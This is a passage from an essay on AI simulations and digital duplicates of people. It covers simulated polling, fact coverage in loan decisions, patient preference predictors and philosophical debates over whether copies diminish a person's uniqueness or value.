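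The method works without individual fidelity because it only needs the average error to be right. In the same study, predictions for individuals were typically off by 815 to 1,418 calories a day, while the average person reported eating 1,766. Some women in their late sixties had the same recorded weight range, ethnicity and diet but reported eating anything from about 500 to 2,500 calories. A simulation that gave them all the same number could be exactly right on average but useless to a dietitian treating any one of them. It would reach only the lowest of the three levels of fidelity, agreement with the average.

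Applying the same correction to everyone can also improve the overall estimate while making the estimate for one group worse. In the calorie data, it reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but raised it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. Anyone who wants to report results for women needs enough real women in the sample to check those results.

### Why people may still want to be asked

If a simulated poll gives an accurate estimate, it is not obvious what anyone has lost. Most people never take part in an ordinary poll either, so not being asked can't be the whole complaint. But in an ordinary poll some people do answer, and their answers could surprise whoever paid for it.

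Suppose a town council wants to close a library on weekdays, and a simulation correctly predicts that 70% of residents would accept this. If asked, residents might have told the council that their children wait for the school bus at the library, which nobody had thought to include in the question. They could also have changed their minds after talking to a neighbor. A simulation can generate objections too, but only ones the model can infer from the information it already has.

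Even a perfect forecast of an election would not be a reason to cancel the vote, because voting is how people decide who governs them, not only a way to find out what they think. This objection is weaker when simulated answers replace a poll, which has much less authority than a vote. It hardly applies to a company testing the color of a shampoo bottle, but it is stronger when a politician uses simulated answers to claim public support.

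In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), two researchers discuss how consulting simulations instead of people could affect politics. Claudio Novelli of Yale points out that the outliers whom models simulate poorly often change other people's opinions. His team would accept simulated focus groups for brainstorming within a party but not for a decision such as whether to join an alliance. Jennifer Stromer-Galley of Syracuse University worries that leaders will learn what the public thinks from AI and repeat it to the public, which may then adopt this artificial picture of itself. The interview offers no evidence that this has happened.

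Krsteski and colleagues note that widespread simulation could also take away the income people earn by answering surveys.

### Decisions about a person

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a poll, but not in a decision about one person's loan application. Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, study systems that describe every applicant with the same list of facts. Different facts matter for different people, so no fixed list describes everyone equally well, which Elstner and Potthast call the individual representation problem.

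Their remedy is first to ask people which facts about themselves bear on the decision. A fact's prevalence is the share of people who name it, and the bank keeps only the facts that reach a prevalence threshold it sets. This makes good statistical sense because, if only four of 400 past applicants mention a fact, the bank can't reliably learn whether it predicts repayment.

Coverage measures how much of a person's own list is kept. Suppose Mara tells a bank that she has a permanent job, supports a disabled brother, paid off her late father's debts, and earns rent from a boat mooring. Among all applicants, 60% mention a permanent job, 8% a dependent relative, 4% a parent's debts and 1% a mooring. If the bank keeps only facts that at least 10% of applicants mention, it keeps one of Mara's four, so her coverage is 25%.

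Tom names a permanent job (60%), a car loan (50%), a mortgage (45%) and savings (30%). The table shows what happens to both of them as the threshold rises.

| Threshold | Mara's coverage | Tom's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 75% | 100% |
| 5% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 25% | 100% |
| 35% | 25% | 75% |

Mara loses three of her four facts before Tom loses any. This can happen even if the bank is not prejudiced against her, because the rule removes rare facts first and Mara's facts are rare.

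Elstner and Potthast also give a stricter formula for coverage, the Jaccard index, which divides the number of facts on both lists by the number on at least one. If the bank's list has ten facts, Mara shares one of the 13 facts on the two lists and scores about 8%, while Tom shares four of ten and scores 40%. Facts that the bank uses but the applicant considers irrelevant lower the score. In their own test, though, the researchers measure the share of the person's facts that survive, as in the table.

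That test used an invented population of 400 people in four groups, the largest with about 60% of the people and the smallest with about 5%. The people could name up to 570 facts, 300 of which were rare personal ones.

| Threshold | Facts kept | Average coverage | Coverage of the worst-covered group | Accuracy of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 539 | 98.9% | 98.7% | 68.8% |
| 2% | 236 | 91.8% | 70.8% | 71.7% |
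| 10% | 95 | 70.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% |
| 45% | 10 | 20.2% | 19.9% | 51.8% |

A threshold of 2% hardly changes average coverage but removes nearly a third of the smallest group's facts. Accuracy rises by about three points, which is less than the measurement uncertainty. The final system kept only one of the 300 rare personal facts.

Low coverage did not reliably mean worse predictions, though. Accuracy was 72.7% for the smallest group and 73.4% for the largest. The second-largest group had the highest coverage but the lowest accuracy, 63.3%. The smallest group had only 22 people, so its figure is rough, but coverage and accuracy clearly measure different things. Elstner and Potthast care about coverage partly because a correct decision can still rest on the wrong reasons. Their data are invented, so they show how the mechanism works but not how large the effect is among real borrowers.

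They propose that institutions publish what their system leaves out and tell each applicant their coverage, the share of facts about them that the system keeps. A human reviewer would handle cases with low coverage. In the test, one newcomer's report showed that the system kept 20 of 29 facts, a coverage of 69%, and flagged the case for review.

This depends on people knowing which facts matter, and the researchers admit that people may forget or misjudge them. Articulate people would have an advantage, and everyone would have to reveal more about themselves. Loan applicants also have a reason to name only the facts that help them.

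An interview transcript can give a digital twin all four of Mara's facts, but a rare fact in the profile can still have little effect on the result. The twins in the mega-study relied on demographics even with hundreds of other answers in the prompt.

### Decisions on a person's behalf

Hospitals may use a profile to represent a patient who can't speak. When a patient is unconscious, doctors usually ask a relative to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question of fact, what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that doctors should follow that decision. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains that most people never write instructions for their care, and that existing instructions often don't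 fit the situation.

Relatives are not very good at guessing a patient's wishes, either. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that their accuracy rarely exceeds 68%.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with formally proposing in 2014, before today's language models, using a statistical model to predict what an incapacitated patient would want. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and the model would base its prediction on the preferences of similar people. Critics objected that this threatens the patient's autonomy, because the decision should follow the patient's own values and not the habits of people of the same age, race or income.

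Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, tried to meet this objection by proposing a language model fine-tuned on the patient's own writing, such as social media posts. They also point out that relatives agonize over having sole responsibility for the choice, so a prediction could relieve them of some of that burden.

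*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personalized version too. For example, if a woman once wrote to her sister that she would never want to live on a ventilator, a model would be unnecessary because the doctors could use the message itself. If she never wrote about anything of the kind, the model would be unhelpful, since it would have to infer her wishes from posts about her garden and her job. The predictor would be most useful between these extremes, when many scattered remarks suggest the same preference and no relative has time to find them. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) have since defended the approach again in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

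Medical records also raise a fairness problem. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* points out that they reflect the institution's view and often omit the preferences of marginalized patients. Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of different views about the end of life. A model can't determine from the record which of these reasons explains a particular patient's choice.

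Overall accuracy would be a poor way to judge any such predictor. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would refuse a treatment and 30 would want it. A program that always answers "refuse" is right for 70 patients, compared with 68 for the relatives, but it is wrong for all 30 who want the treatment. If the relatives are equally accurate in both groups, they are right for about 48 of the 70 who would refuse and 20 of the 30 who want the treatment.

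A personalized predictor is therefore worth having only if it can identify the 30. There is little direct evidence on whether it could, and the indirect evidence is discouraging. Giving GPT-4 more Facebook posts did not reliably improve its estimates of personality, and a model that sounds like Daniel Dennett would not necessarily choose as Dennett did. To test a predictor fairly, researchers would ask patients about realistic treatment choices and compare the predictions with the patients' answers, their relatives' guesses and the most common choice. They would also ask the patients again later, since people may change their minds.

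### Being treated as an individual

Mara and the 30 patients seem to share the complaint that somebody treated them as a type. Philosophers disagree about what treating them as individuals would mean.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argued in a 2011 article, *We Are All Different*, that treating someone as an individual can't mean avoiding generalizations. Even a personal fact, such as Mara's repayment of her father's debts, helps a bank predict whether she will repay a loan only because people who repay one debt tend to repay others. On this account, a bank treats Mara as an individual if it uses all the relevant information it can reasonably get, which may include statistics. A lender that looks only at her postcode when her payment history is available fails this test, but one that uses both may pass.

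In his 2013 essay *Treating People as Individuals*, Benjamin Eidelson cares more about the kind of information. He argues that treating people as individuals requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of how they have used their autonomy to shape their lives, and not judging their future choices in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves. On this view, Mara's choice to repay debts that were not hers matters in a way that her age doesn't, even if her age predicts repayment equally well.

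The two accounts can disagree about the same digital twin. If a bank gives a model Mara's full interview, it has gathered all the relevant information and may satisfy Lippert-Rasmussen's account. But if the model mostly relies on her demographics, the bank has not given her choices reasonable weight and fails Eidelson's test. How the model uses the profile therefore matters morally, but the applicant can't see this and the bank may not know it.

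In *The Right to Be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), Sarah Cen and Manish Raghavan argue that anyone who applies a statistical rule to a person should seriously consider that the rule may be wrong about that person, and more seriously the more harm a mistake would do. They don't claim that everyone is an exception. Whether it is acceptable to use the rule depends on how much harm it could cause, how closely it fits the individual and how uncertain it is. More data about the person isn't enough to justify using the rule, because a detailed prediction can still be very uncertain.

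This is the most practical of these accounts for simulations, because the risk of a mistaken medical decision calls for much more caution than the risk of a mistaken advertisement. It also requires a simulation to estimate its own uncertainty accurately, which current models don't do reliably. GPT-5 mini, for example, was overconfident in the policy study by Shor and colleagues.

### Human judges generalize too

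Defenders of statistical decisions have a good reply to much of this. A loan officer who meets Mara also relies on general beliefs, perhaps that people who arrive on time repay on time, and nobody can check those beliefs the way they can check a model. In his 2003 book *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Frederick Schauer argues that judging by generalization is unavoidable and often fair. The relatives' 68% supports the point, since love and long acquaintance did not make them accurate.

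The reply refutes the claim that only machines treat people as types, but it is a weaker answer to two other concerns. A loan officer who hears about Mara's mooring for the first time can work out that rent is income without having seen 50 similar cases. A language model can in principle do the same, though a fixed list of facts can't, so in that respect the model is closer to the loan officer than to the older systems that Elstner and Potthast study.

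The other concern is that if every bank uses the same model and it misjudges Mara, she gets the same refusal everywhere. Loan officers make different mistakes, so if one misjudges her, another may not. It is unclear how far this concern applies to language models. Verasight combined GPT with Claude and found the overall error essentially unchanged, which suggests that the models share some biases. But Ratto found that three leading models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways.

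Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already limits some of these decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, for decisions that a law authorizes and for explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The article might therefore cover a bank that relied on a digital twin's answers, but it would not cover a simulated poll, which produces no decision about any particular person.

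### Growing into the profile

A wrong profile may also become less wrong over time, if the person changes to fit it. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt worried about this in a 2019 article, *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*. Hildebrandt accepts that a person can be profiled but argues that one can always compute a different profile from the same life, so no profile is final. People develop partly by anticipating how others see them, and they need some freedom from any single description to do so. Hildebrandt therefore wants those who profile people to test rival ways of modeling the same person. Digital twins illustrate how profiles of one person can differ, since the same record produced noticeably different twins when researchers changed the model or the text format.

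Several findings suggest that people respond to how others classify them. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek reported in 2016 that people who believed an advertisement was targeted at them because of their browsing came to see themselves as more like the customer it implied, for instance as someone who cared more about the environment. The effect depended on the label partly matching their past behavior. In studies from 2025 with more than 13,000 participants, Jonas Goergen and colleagues found that people who thought an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive, because they believed the AI would value this.

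These experiments measure short-term changes in how people describe themselves, and a job applicant who plays up their analytical side may be no more analytical at home than before. Evidence on lasting change is weaker. Researchers have looked for it in schools for decades by studying whether pupils come to match their teachers' expectations. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded in a 2005 review that they sometimes do, but the effects are usually small. None of these studies tested digital twins. An experiment could do so by showing people a twin's predictions, some deliberately wrong, and checking months later whether their choices had moved toward those predictions.

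A profile can also come true without changing anyone's mind. If a supermarket decides from Ruth's profile that she never buys juice, it may stop sending her juice coupons and eventually stop stocking the pouches at her local shop. Ruth then buys none, so her purchase record matches the prediction. Her grandson still drinks nothing else, but the record now contains even less evidence of him.

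## Whether a copy makes a person less unique or less valuable

A bank that misjudges Mara from a poor profile treats her unfairly, but it doesn't make her less valuable. Philosophers have asked whether a copy could make a person less valuable just by existing, even if it were accurate and nobody misused it. Their answers depend on what makes a person valuable, and especially on whether being unique is part of it.

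### The scarcity thesis

Danaher and Nyholm (2024) started the current debate with *Digital Duplicates and the Scarcity Problem*. They define a digital duplicate as an artificial recreation, even a partial one, of a real person. Their examples include DigiDan, the model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings, and the lifelike robot that the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro made of himself.

The argument starts from the idea that people are scarce. Someone with 80 or 90 years to live might become a doctor or a musician, but is unlikely to be a lawyer and an entrepreneur as well. Nobody can be in two places at once, and there is only one of each person. According to the scarcity thesis, this scarcity "contributes to or heightens the value" of someone's life, or of parts of it such as particular choices.

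The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued that AI systems should not count as equal members of the moral community, partly because they, unlike humans, can be copied. Bryson and Andreas Theodorou add that destroying an AI tool, unlike a human death, does not risk the loss of a unique perspective.

If the thesis is right, digital duplicates look like a threat:

1. A person's scarcity adds to the value of their life.
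2. A digital duplicate makes the person less scarce.
3. So a digital duplicate makes the person's life less valuable.

Danaher and Nyholm find this argument initially plausible but doubt both premises. Against premise 1, they cite the view that scarcity is a tragedy that limits what a life can be worth. A surgeon, for example, doesn't have a better life because she can operate on only one patient at a time. Against premise 2, they distinguish two kinds of scarcity.

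Instrumental scarcity is the limit on how many goals a person can serve, at once or over time. Duplicates can reduce this scarcity, which could raise or lower the person's value. Suppose a singing teacher gives 20 lessons a week at $80 each, and her duplicate gives another 1,000 at $5. If the competition pushes the price of her own lessons down to $50, her weekly income still rises from $1,600 to $6,000, but each hour of her time is worth less. If pupils who began with the duplicate then want the real teacher, her price might rise instead. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* describes a related criticism by Miyahara and Shimizu, who worry that cloning rare talents erodes their value. These changes affect what the teacher's work is worth to others, and it would take a further argument to show that her life is worth less.

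A person's intrinsic scarcity doesn't depend on what they contribute. Danaher and Nyholm imagine that you have an identical conjoined twin with a separate brain, who sees and experiences many of the same things. If you died, the twin could not replace you. Danaher and Nyholm conclude that duplicates don't reduce this kind of scarcity and may even increase it.

They support this conclusion partly by saying that nobody can duplicate an individual completely, so a duplicate is only ever a partial extension or representation of someone. This argument would fail if technology ever produced a complete duplicate. Their other argument, that even extremely similar twins are not interchangeable, would still hold because it already allows for close similarity.

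### Disputes over the two premises

Lundgren (2024), in *There is No Scarcity Problem*, rejects the claim that duplicates make people less valuable. Lundgren says that because duplicating people is so easy, this claim would be one of the most important insights in the ethics of technology if it were true, but concludes that it has no support.

Premise 1 can be disputed. Identical twins are less distinctive than other people in many respects, but people don't think a twin's life is worth less than an only child's. Even if people are scarce, their value may not come from their scarcity.

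Sweeney (2024), in *Avatars and the value of human uniqueness*, argues against premise 2. She uses "avatar" for a digital representation of a real person that can act without that person controlling it. A thing becomes less scarce only if there is more of it, and nobody takes an avatar of a doctor to be the doctor, so the doctor is as scarce as before. Danaher and Nyholm acknowledge this difficulty. Sweeney extends the point to instrumental scarcity, arguing that if the avatar is not the doctor, its actions are not hers, so she achieves no more than before.

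This extension is less convincing. A contract that a lawyer signs for a client binds the client, although nobody confuses the two. People can count a representative's actions as someone's own for a particular purpose, and the singing teacher may well take the credit and the blame for her duplicate's lessons. Patrone's *The Virtual as Personal* (2024) defends a more radical alternative, that a person extends into virtual realms. If that were right, the avatar might be part of the doctor, and Sweeney's premise that they are separate would fail.

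In *Digital Duplicates and Personal Scarcity*, Nyholm (2024) replied to Lundgren and another group of critics. He describes the original paper as concerned with how duplication might seem to affect people's value both as unique individuals and as scarce resources. The singing teacher is a scarce resource to her pupils and a unique individual to her daughter, so a duplicate could change a great deal for the pupils without changing anything for the daughter. The original paper also called the threat prima facie, meaning that it appears real at first but might turn out not to be on closer examination. Nyholm and Lundgren therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, though they still disagree about whether the threat was plausible to begin with.

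### Scarce relationships and scarce groups

In *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value*, Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) find the idea of intrinsic scarcity unclear. Sometimes it seems to mean that there is only one of each person, and sometimes that each person has their own subjective point of view. If someone lives longer than expected, there is still only one of her, but there is more of her experience, so she has become less scarce only in the second sense.

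They add relational scarcity, the limit on how many meaningful relationships a person can have and how deep these can be. A duplicate could let a person have more of them. An influencer's followers could all chat with the influencer's duplicate, and a lonely grandmother abroad could talk to her grandson's duplicate between his calls, with a summary sent to him. If the duplicate handles routine conversations, the grandson may also have more time for the people he cares about most.

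Voinea and colleagues imagine a person sending a duplicate to spend time with a close friend, Eve. The duplicate may sound like the person, but that person doesn't experience the conversation, and Eve is talking to an imitation. Voinea and colleagues argue that a relationship has value for its own sake only if both partners experience it. This premise is open to dispute, and they mention advanced dementia as a possible exception. They also assume that the duplicate isn't conscious. Even if it were, the experience would belong to the duplicate, so Eve would have made a new friend without spending any time with the old one.

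In *Digital Duplicates and Collective Scarcity*, Lange extends the argument to groups. Organized groups such as boards and sports teams need people to fill roles, and a duplicate could stand in for an absent board member. But a video-game team made up of duplicates might keep winning while losing the trust and camaraderie that made it worth belonging to. For groups that share a culture or an identity, the danger is misrepresentation, because duplicates could spread a community's traditions widely while detaching them from its members' lives.

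Lange's account uses "scarcity" differently from the original thesis, in which scarcity makes a person more valuable. In Lange's account, a group suffers from intrinsic scarcity when it lacks cohesion and trust, which makes it less valuable. Relational scarcity is also mostly a limit that people would be glad to escape. Both arguments identify real gains and losses, but they don't depend on premise 1 and would hold even if the scarcity thesis were false.

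### Why people refuse the swap

One way to test whether a person's value depends on a lack of similar people is to imagine a perfect substitute. *Irreplaceability and Unique Value* (Grau, 2004) does this, starting from a real project that spent $2.3 million trying to clone a dog called Missy. Her owners knew that the clone would not be Missy, but they wanted to go on loving what they had loved in her. Some critics called them too sentimental. Grau suspects the opposite, because love that moves so easily to a similar dog looks like love of traits such as a shiny coat and a playful temperament.

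Grau then applies the same thought to people by imagining that a close friend of yours is leaving for a planet exactly like Earth. She will pursue the same plans there with the same success, but you will never hear from her again. An exact physical and psychological duplicate will take over her life here. Most people would find this disturbing. Your friend will be fine and you will have someone with all her qualities, so you must be losing something else. Grau also reverses the case, so that your friend stays and a duplicate replaces you. If she didn't mind, you would have reason to doubt that she had ever loved you.

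In the swap test, you are offered an exact replica in exchange for a particular person. Refusing seems natural but is hard to justify. Pascal argued that we never love a person, only qualities, since smallpox can destroy a woman's beauty, and with it her admirer's love, without killing her. But if we love something other than her qualities, that thing seems to be featureless, and so impossible to love.

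Grau rejects this choice, drawing on a remark by the philosopher Saul Kripke. A wooden table is a particular thing that has qualities, rather than a bundle of those qualities or a bare thing hidden behind them. Likewise, people can love a particular person who is funny and kind without loving funniness and kindness wherever they occur.

That explains what people love, but not whether loving it is reasonable. Someone who loves a friend for her humor seems to have the same reason to love anyone equally funny. Grau answers that love is not entirely based on reasons, though this doesn't make it irrational, and that two people's shared history makes them irreplaceable to each other. Nobody else, including a duplicate made yesterday, can have that history.

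This attachment doesn't rest on a belief that no duplicate exists, which matters for premise 1. Grau cites Harry Frankfurt, who imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter and was sure he would not conclude that he had been wrong to love her as he did. Someone who learned that perfect duplication was possible could also go on valuing their friends as before, in which case the friends' value to those who love them would never have depended on scarcity.

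McGinn, in *The Value of a Life*, appeals to the opposite intuition by imagining a million duplicates of you spread over the universe, able to do, feel and think everything you can. In that case, McGinn says, nothing about you would be irreplaceable. If you died and a duplicate stepped in, even your spouse might not notice. But a spouse who doesn't notice may still have lost something, just as a person can be robbed without finding out. Grau's case is a better test of what you care about because you know about the swap.

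The test shows that people refuse, but it doesn't show whether they are right to or explain why they do. Philosophers still disagree about the explanation. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* considers parents who can exchange their small child, Ada, for Eva, who has every quality they value in Ada. It argues that three prominent explanations of why a loved one is irreplaceable fall short, and proposes one based on desire.

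### Properties that no copy can acquire

Bradford (2023), in *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons*, distinguishes two kinds of uniqueness. One is qualitative uniqueness, which something has when it differs from the other members of its kind while they resemble one another, like a misprinted stamp. This kind of uniqueness often has no value, as with a toothbrush that leaves the factory twisted like a corkscrew and can't be used. If being different added value, there would be some reason to destroy all but one Stradivarius violin to make the survivor more distinctive, but Bradford sees no reason at all to do so.

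Qualitative uniqueness explains the value of people even less well. Every person is different, but so is every snowflake, and nobody treasures each snowflake for being different. Sweeney adds that if one person died and another were born, the world would contain just as many unique people as before, yet something would still have been lost.

The other kind of uniqueness comes from history. A piano that belonged to the pianist Glenn Gould has a property that no other object can newly acquire, because Gould is dead. Bradford calls such properties unreinstantiable, meaning that nothing can come to have them again. An object has irreplaceable value when the properties that make it good are unreinstantiable. The Sistine Chapel's ceiling is an example, because even if someone painted a better one, it wouldn't be by Michelangelo.

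Nearly everything has some unrepeatable history, so that alone can't make a thing irreplaceable. Bradford (2024), in *Irreplaceable Value*, adds that the history must be central to what makes the thing good. A cloud at sunset contains specks of dust with their own long pasts, but other dust would have made it just as beautiful. In contrast, part of the value of a nineteenth-century chair's worn surface is that generations of people produced it by using the chair.

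Irreplaceability also has degrees. Bradford thinks that reasons to protect such objects grow faster and faster as their number falls, and illustrates this with a curve, where x is the number of objects left:

strength of reasons = 100/x

About 650 Stradivarius violins survive, which gives each a strength of about 0.15. With two left it would be 50, and with one, 100. These numbers are only illustrative, but replicas don't matter on this account. If a factory made a million perfect copies of the last Stradivarius, x would still be 1, because Stradivari made none of them.

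Bradford says that people's histories don't fully explain their irreplaceable value. One painting can be more valuable than another, whereas persons have what Kant called a dignity and not a price. A person's history could also have been different, but persons seem to be necessarily irreplaceable, simply because they are persons.

Bradford also distinguishes being irreplaceable to somebody from being irreplaceable in a way that gives everyone reasons. A child's drawing on the refrigerator is irreplaceable only to the family. Your partner is also irreplaceable to you, but everyone, even a stranger, has reasons to protect your partner's life. A theory that explains only love therefore explains only part of the value of persons.

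### Shared history and the perfect copy

Sweeney (2025), in *Persons, Unique Value and Avatars*, nevertheless applies Bradford's idea to people. On her account, something has unique value if it meets three conditions:

1. It has a unique set of relational properties, which it has through its connections to other things.
2. Nothing can newly acquire at least one of these properties.
3. Society values the properties that nothing can newly acquire.

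Her example is a woman, Beatrice, who once touched Axel's hand. A perfect replica of Beatrice, with the same body and memories, would remember touching Axel's hand and could touch it now. But the replica was not there on the earlier occasion, and no improvement in technology could change that, so Beatrice remains unique. This also explains why a replica fails the swap test for people who share a past with her.

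The third condition is needed because an unrepeatable history isn't enough to give an object unique value. An ordinary coffee mug has one, since it came off a particular production line at a particular moment, but nobody cares about that. The funeral mask of Tutankhamun has unique value because people care that it covered the pharaoh's face.

Sweeney accepts that this makes a person's unique value contingent, the feature that worried Bradford. She argues that no account could make it necessary, because only a person's inner properties could guarantee uniqueness in every possible case, and someone could in principle copy those.

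This view is harder to apply to newborns. If Ada is an hour old, her parents have almost no shared past with her, yet they would surely refuse to swap her for Eva. Sweeney could reply that the pregnancy and the birth already connect them. An abandoned baby whom nobody knows is a harder case, because no one values any particular part of its history. Sweeney doesn't claim that uniqueness accounts for all of a person's value, so the baby can still matter as much as anyone else, but its value must then come from something other than shared history.

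### Could the difference stop mattering?

A copy can't acquire Beatrice's past, but Sweeney thinks copies could still undermine the value of human uniqueness, because the third condition depends on people's attitudes, which can change. People might get used to avatars standing in for teachers, therapists, former partners and the dead, and come to think it sentimental to insist on the person who was actually present. Beatrice's uniqueness would then no longer matter to anyone, though she would be as unique as ever.

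Sweeney also describes how this could happen without anyone deciding it. If you photocopy a document, you might at first keep track of which sheet is the original, then stop because nobody ever asks for it. You make copies of copies, and eventually throw the original away because it is worn. Society might similarly stop tracking which is the person and which is the avatar.

The analogy is right about how such a change could happen. People often stop making a distinction because it is no longer useful, without concluding that it was mistaken. Language may speed this up. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, note that companies and even academic researchers increasingly claim that an AI can be someone's digital twin, a phrase that makes the two sound equivalent.

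But the photocopy analogy is a weaker guide to what would follow. Photocopies are interchangeable because people want documents mainly for their content, and people still keep track of the original when its history matters, as with a signed will. A person, unlike a document, also has her own view of the matter. Even if everyone else lost track of which one was Beatrice, she would still know, and she would object to being discarded like a worn original.

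A more basic objection is that people can be wrong about what is valuable. If a society stopped caring about its oldest members, most of us would say that they were still valuable and that the society was failing to recognize it. Sweeney's third condition seems to rule out this kind of mistake about unique value, since unique value disappears when society stops valuing the relevant history. Her account is more plausible as an account of how much people treat one another as irreplaceable. That could decline, and the decline would be a loss even if nobody noticed. Bradford's point about the child's drawing also suggests that society's approval isn't needed. If only Axel still cares that Beatrice was there, she is still irreplaceable to him.

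Sweeney also raises the possibility that somebody might come to value an avatar more than the person it represents. If your avatar handles your dealings with a colleague, Stephan, it might laugh at his joke one day and help him with a presentation on another. These events are part of the avatar's history with Stephan, not yours, so he may care more about the avatar than about you. Sweeney finds no good basis for the claim that an original must always matter more than its copy.

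This is believable as a prediction about Stephan's feelings, but it is less clear that he would value the avatar as irreplaceable. The swap test can help. Suppose the company restores the avatar from a backup on another machine, with its records of the joke and the presentation intact. If Stephan doesn't mind, he values a type of service that any adequate copy can provide. Grau makes the same distinction with Jimi Hendrix's guitars, where a collector may want the one Hendrix played at Woodstock or be happy with any he played. If Stephan does mind, it is hard to say what he is attached to, because a program that runs on many machines and receives regular updates has no obvious single original.

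Sweeney expects that some people would mind. In the television comedy *The Good Place*, Michael refuses to destroy his malfunctioning digital assistant, Janet, even though he could easily get an identical one, because he remembers what they have been through together. Such an attachment may be understandable, but it wouldn't make you less valuable. Similarly, if Stephan prefers his dog to you, that affects only your standing with Stephan.

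### Who the copy makes a person seem to be

A copy can also affect someone by changing how other people understand them. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) studies conversational copies trained on a person's data, especially copies of the dead. Practical identity is the values, concerns and commitments through which people understand who they are. It depends heavily on relationships, since being a parent or a friend partly means having a particular child or friend.

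Their paper is mainly about the people who talk to the copy. After a child dies, some parents still feel responsible for the child, so they feel both like parents and not like parents. A copy of someone who has died might help the bereaved hold on to values that the relationship gave them. It might also keep them from adjusting to the loss, and somebody could use it to manipulate how they see themselves.

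They also explain why a copy cannot contain the whole person. It learns from conversations, and people behave differently with different companions. A copy of your grandfather trained on his conversations with you would differ from one trained on his conversations with his drinking buddies. Merging all his relationships into one copy wouldn't obviously help, since a grandmother's copy might then speak to her grandchildren as she once spoke to her lovers. Even the fullest records omit thoughts the person never expressed.

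This affects the person copied, if she is alive. Suppose Nadia's firm trains a copy of her on her work emails, and new colleagues usually consult the copy instead of her. They will get to know someone courteous and cautious, because that is how Nadia writes at work. When she makes a blunt joke in a meeting, they may think she is not being herself. She can correct the copy, put up with the misunderstanding, or become more like her emails. Gossip can also mislead people about her, but a copy can talk to hundreds of people in her voice, and they may take what it says as coming from her.

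None of this makes Nadia less unique, and her history remains hers. But others could come to know her less well as the person she is, and since practical identity depends on relationships, that may eventually affect how she understands herself. The argument is largely conceptual, and nobody has yet followed people like Nadia over time.

### Which arguments depend on a faithful copy

Some of these arguments hold only if the copy reproduces the person accurately, and others would hold however accurate the copy is.

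| Argument | What it requires of the copy |
|---|---|
| A duplicate multiplies what a person can contribute (Danaher and Nyholm) | It does the work as the person would |
| A duplicate can stand in for an absent member of a group (Lange) | It decides as the member would |
| A duplicate can complete a person's projects | The person would have endorsed the result |
| A person remains irreplaceable to those who share their past (Grau, Sweeney) | Nothing, since the argument allows for a perfect copy |
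| A duplicate cannot share an experience on someone's behalf (Voinea and colleagues) | Nothing about accuracy |
| People may stop caring which is the original (Sweeney) | Only that they accept it |

The measured limits of current simulations are relevant to the top three rows. In Twin-2K-500, digital twins recovered only about a tenth of the stable person-by-item signal, the part of a person's answers that is specific to both the person and the question. A duplicate of a financial adviser built this way would therefore mostly give ordinary advice under the adviser's name, and the adviser's unusual judgment would remain as scarce as before. A duplicate might do better on subjects that a long interview covers well, and it might be good enough for fans who mainly want to hear a familiar voice.

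The same limits apply to a duplicate that votes for an absent board member. If it votes as a typical member would, it adds little on routine matters and could do harm on contested ones, where the absent member's own view matters most. The proposed patient preference predictor has the same problem, with more at stake.

Completing someone's projects is more promising, because the person can supply what the model lacks. Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, imagine a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written 80% of her final book. She trains a model on her work, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after her death. If she would have endorsed the result, they think it fair to say that she finished the novel through the model. Her outline leaves the model less to guess about her. She could also test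 the model in advance by having it write a chapter she has already completed and comparing the two. Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, treat replicas as a possible kind of legacy, alongside books, music and art.

Iglesias and colleagues say that their main arguments don't depend on what current language models can do. That is fair for a claim about what would follow from a good copy, but whether anyone has one is still an empirical question. Voinea and colleagues, in the paper on practical identity, cite the 85% result from the Stanford interview study as evidence that a model can replicate a person's attitudes. A model could get most of that score without any information about the person, so the result is much weaker evidence than it seems.

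Better simulations wouldn't change the arguments about shared history. If a future twin predicted every one of Ruth's answers, including the one about juice, it still wouldn't have spent Saturdays with her grandson. Today's poor results are also irrelevant to those arguments, and a defense of human uniqueness that relies on them could fail with the next model.

Poor results also offer little protection against the change in attitudes that Sweeney describes, because people decide whether to accept a copy largely by how it sounds. Experts on Dennett often mistook DigiDan's answers for his, in a test that did not check whether the answers expressed his opinions. If a convincing voice is enough, people could stop turning to the original person long before anyone can copy what that person thinks.
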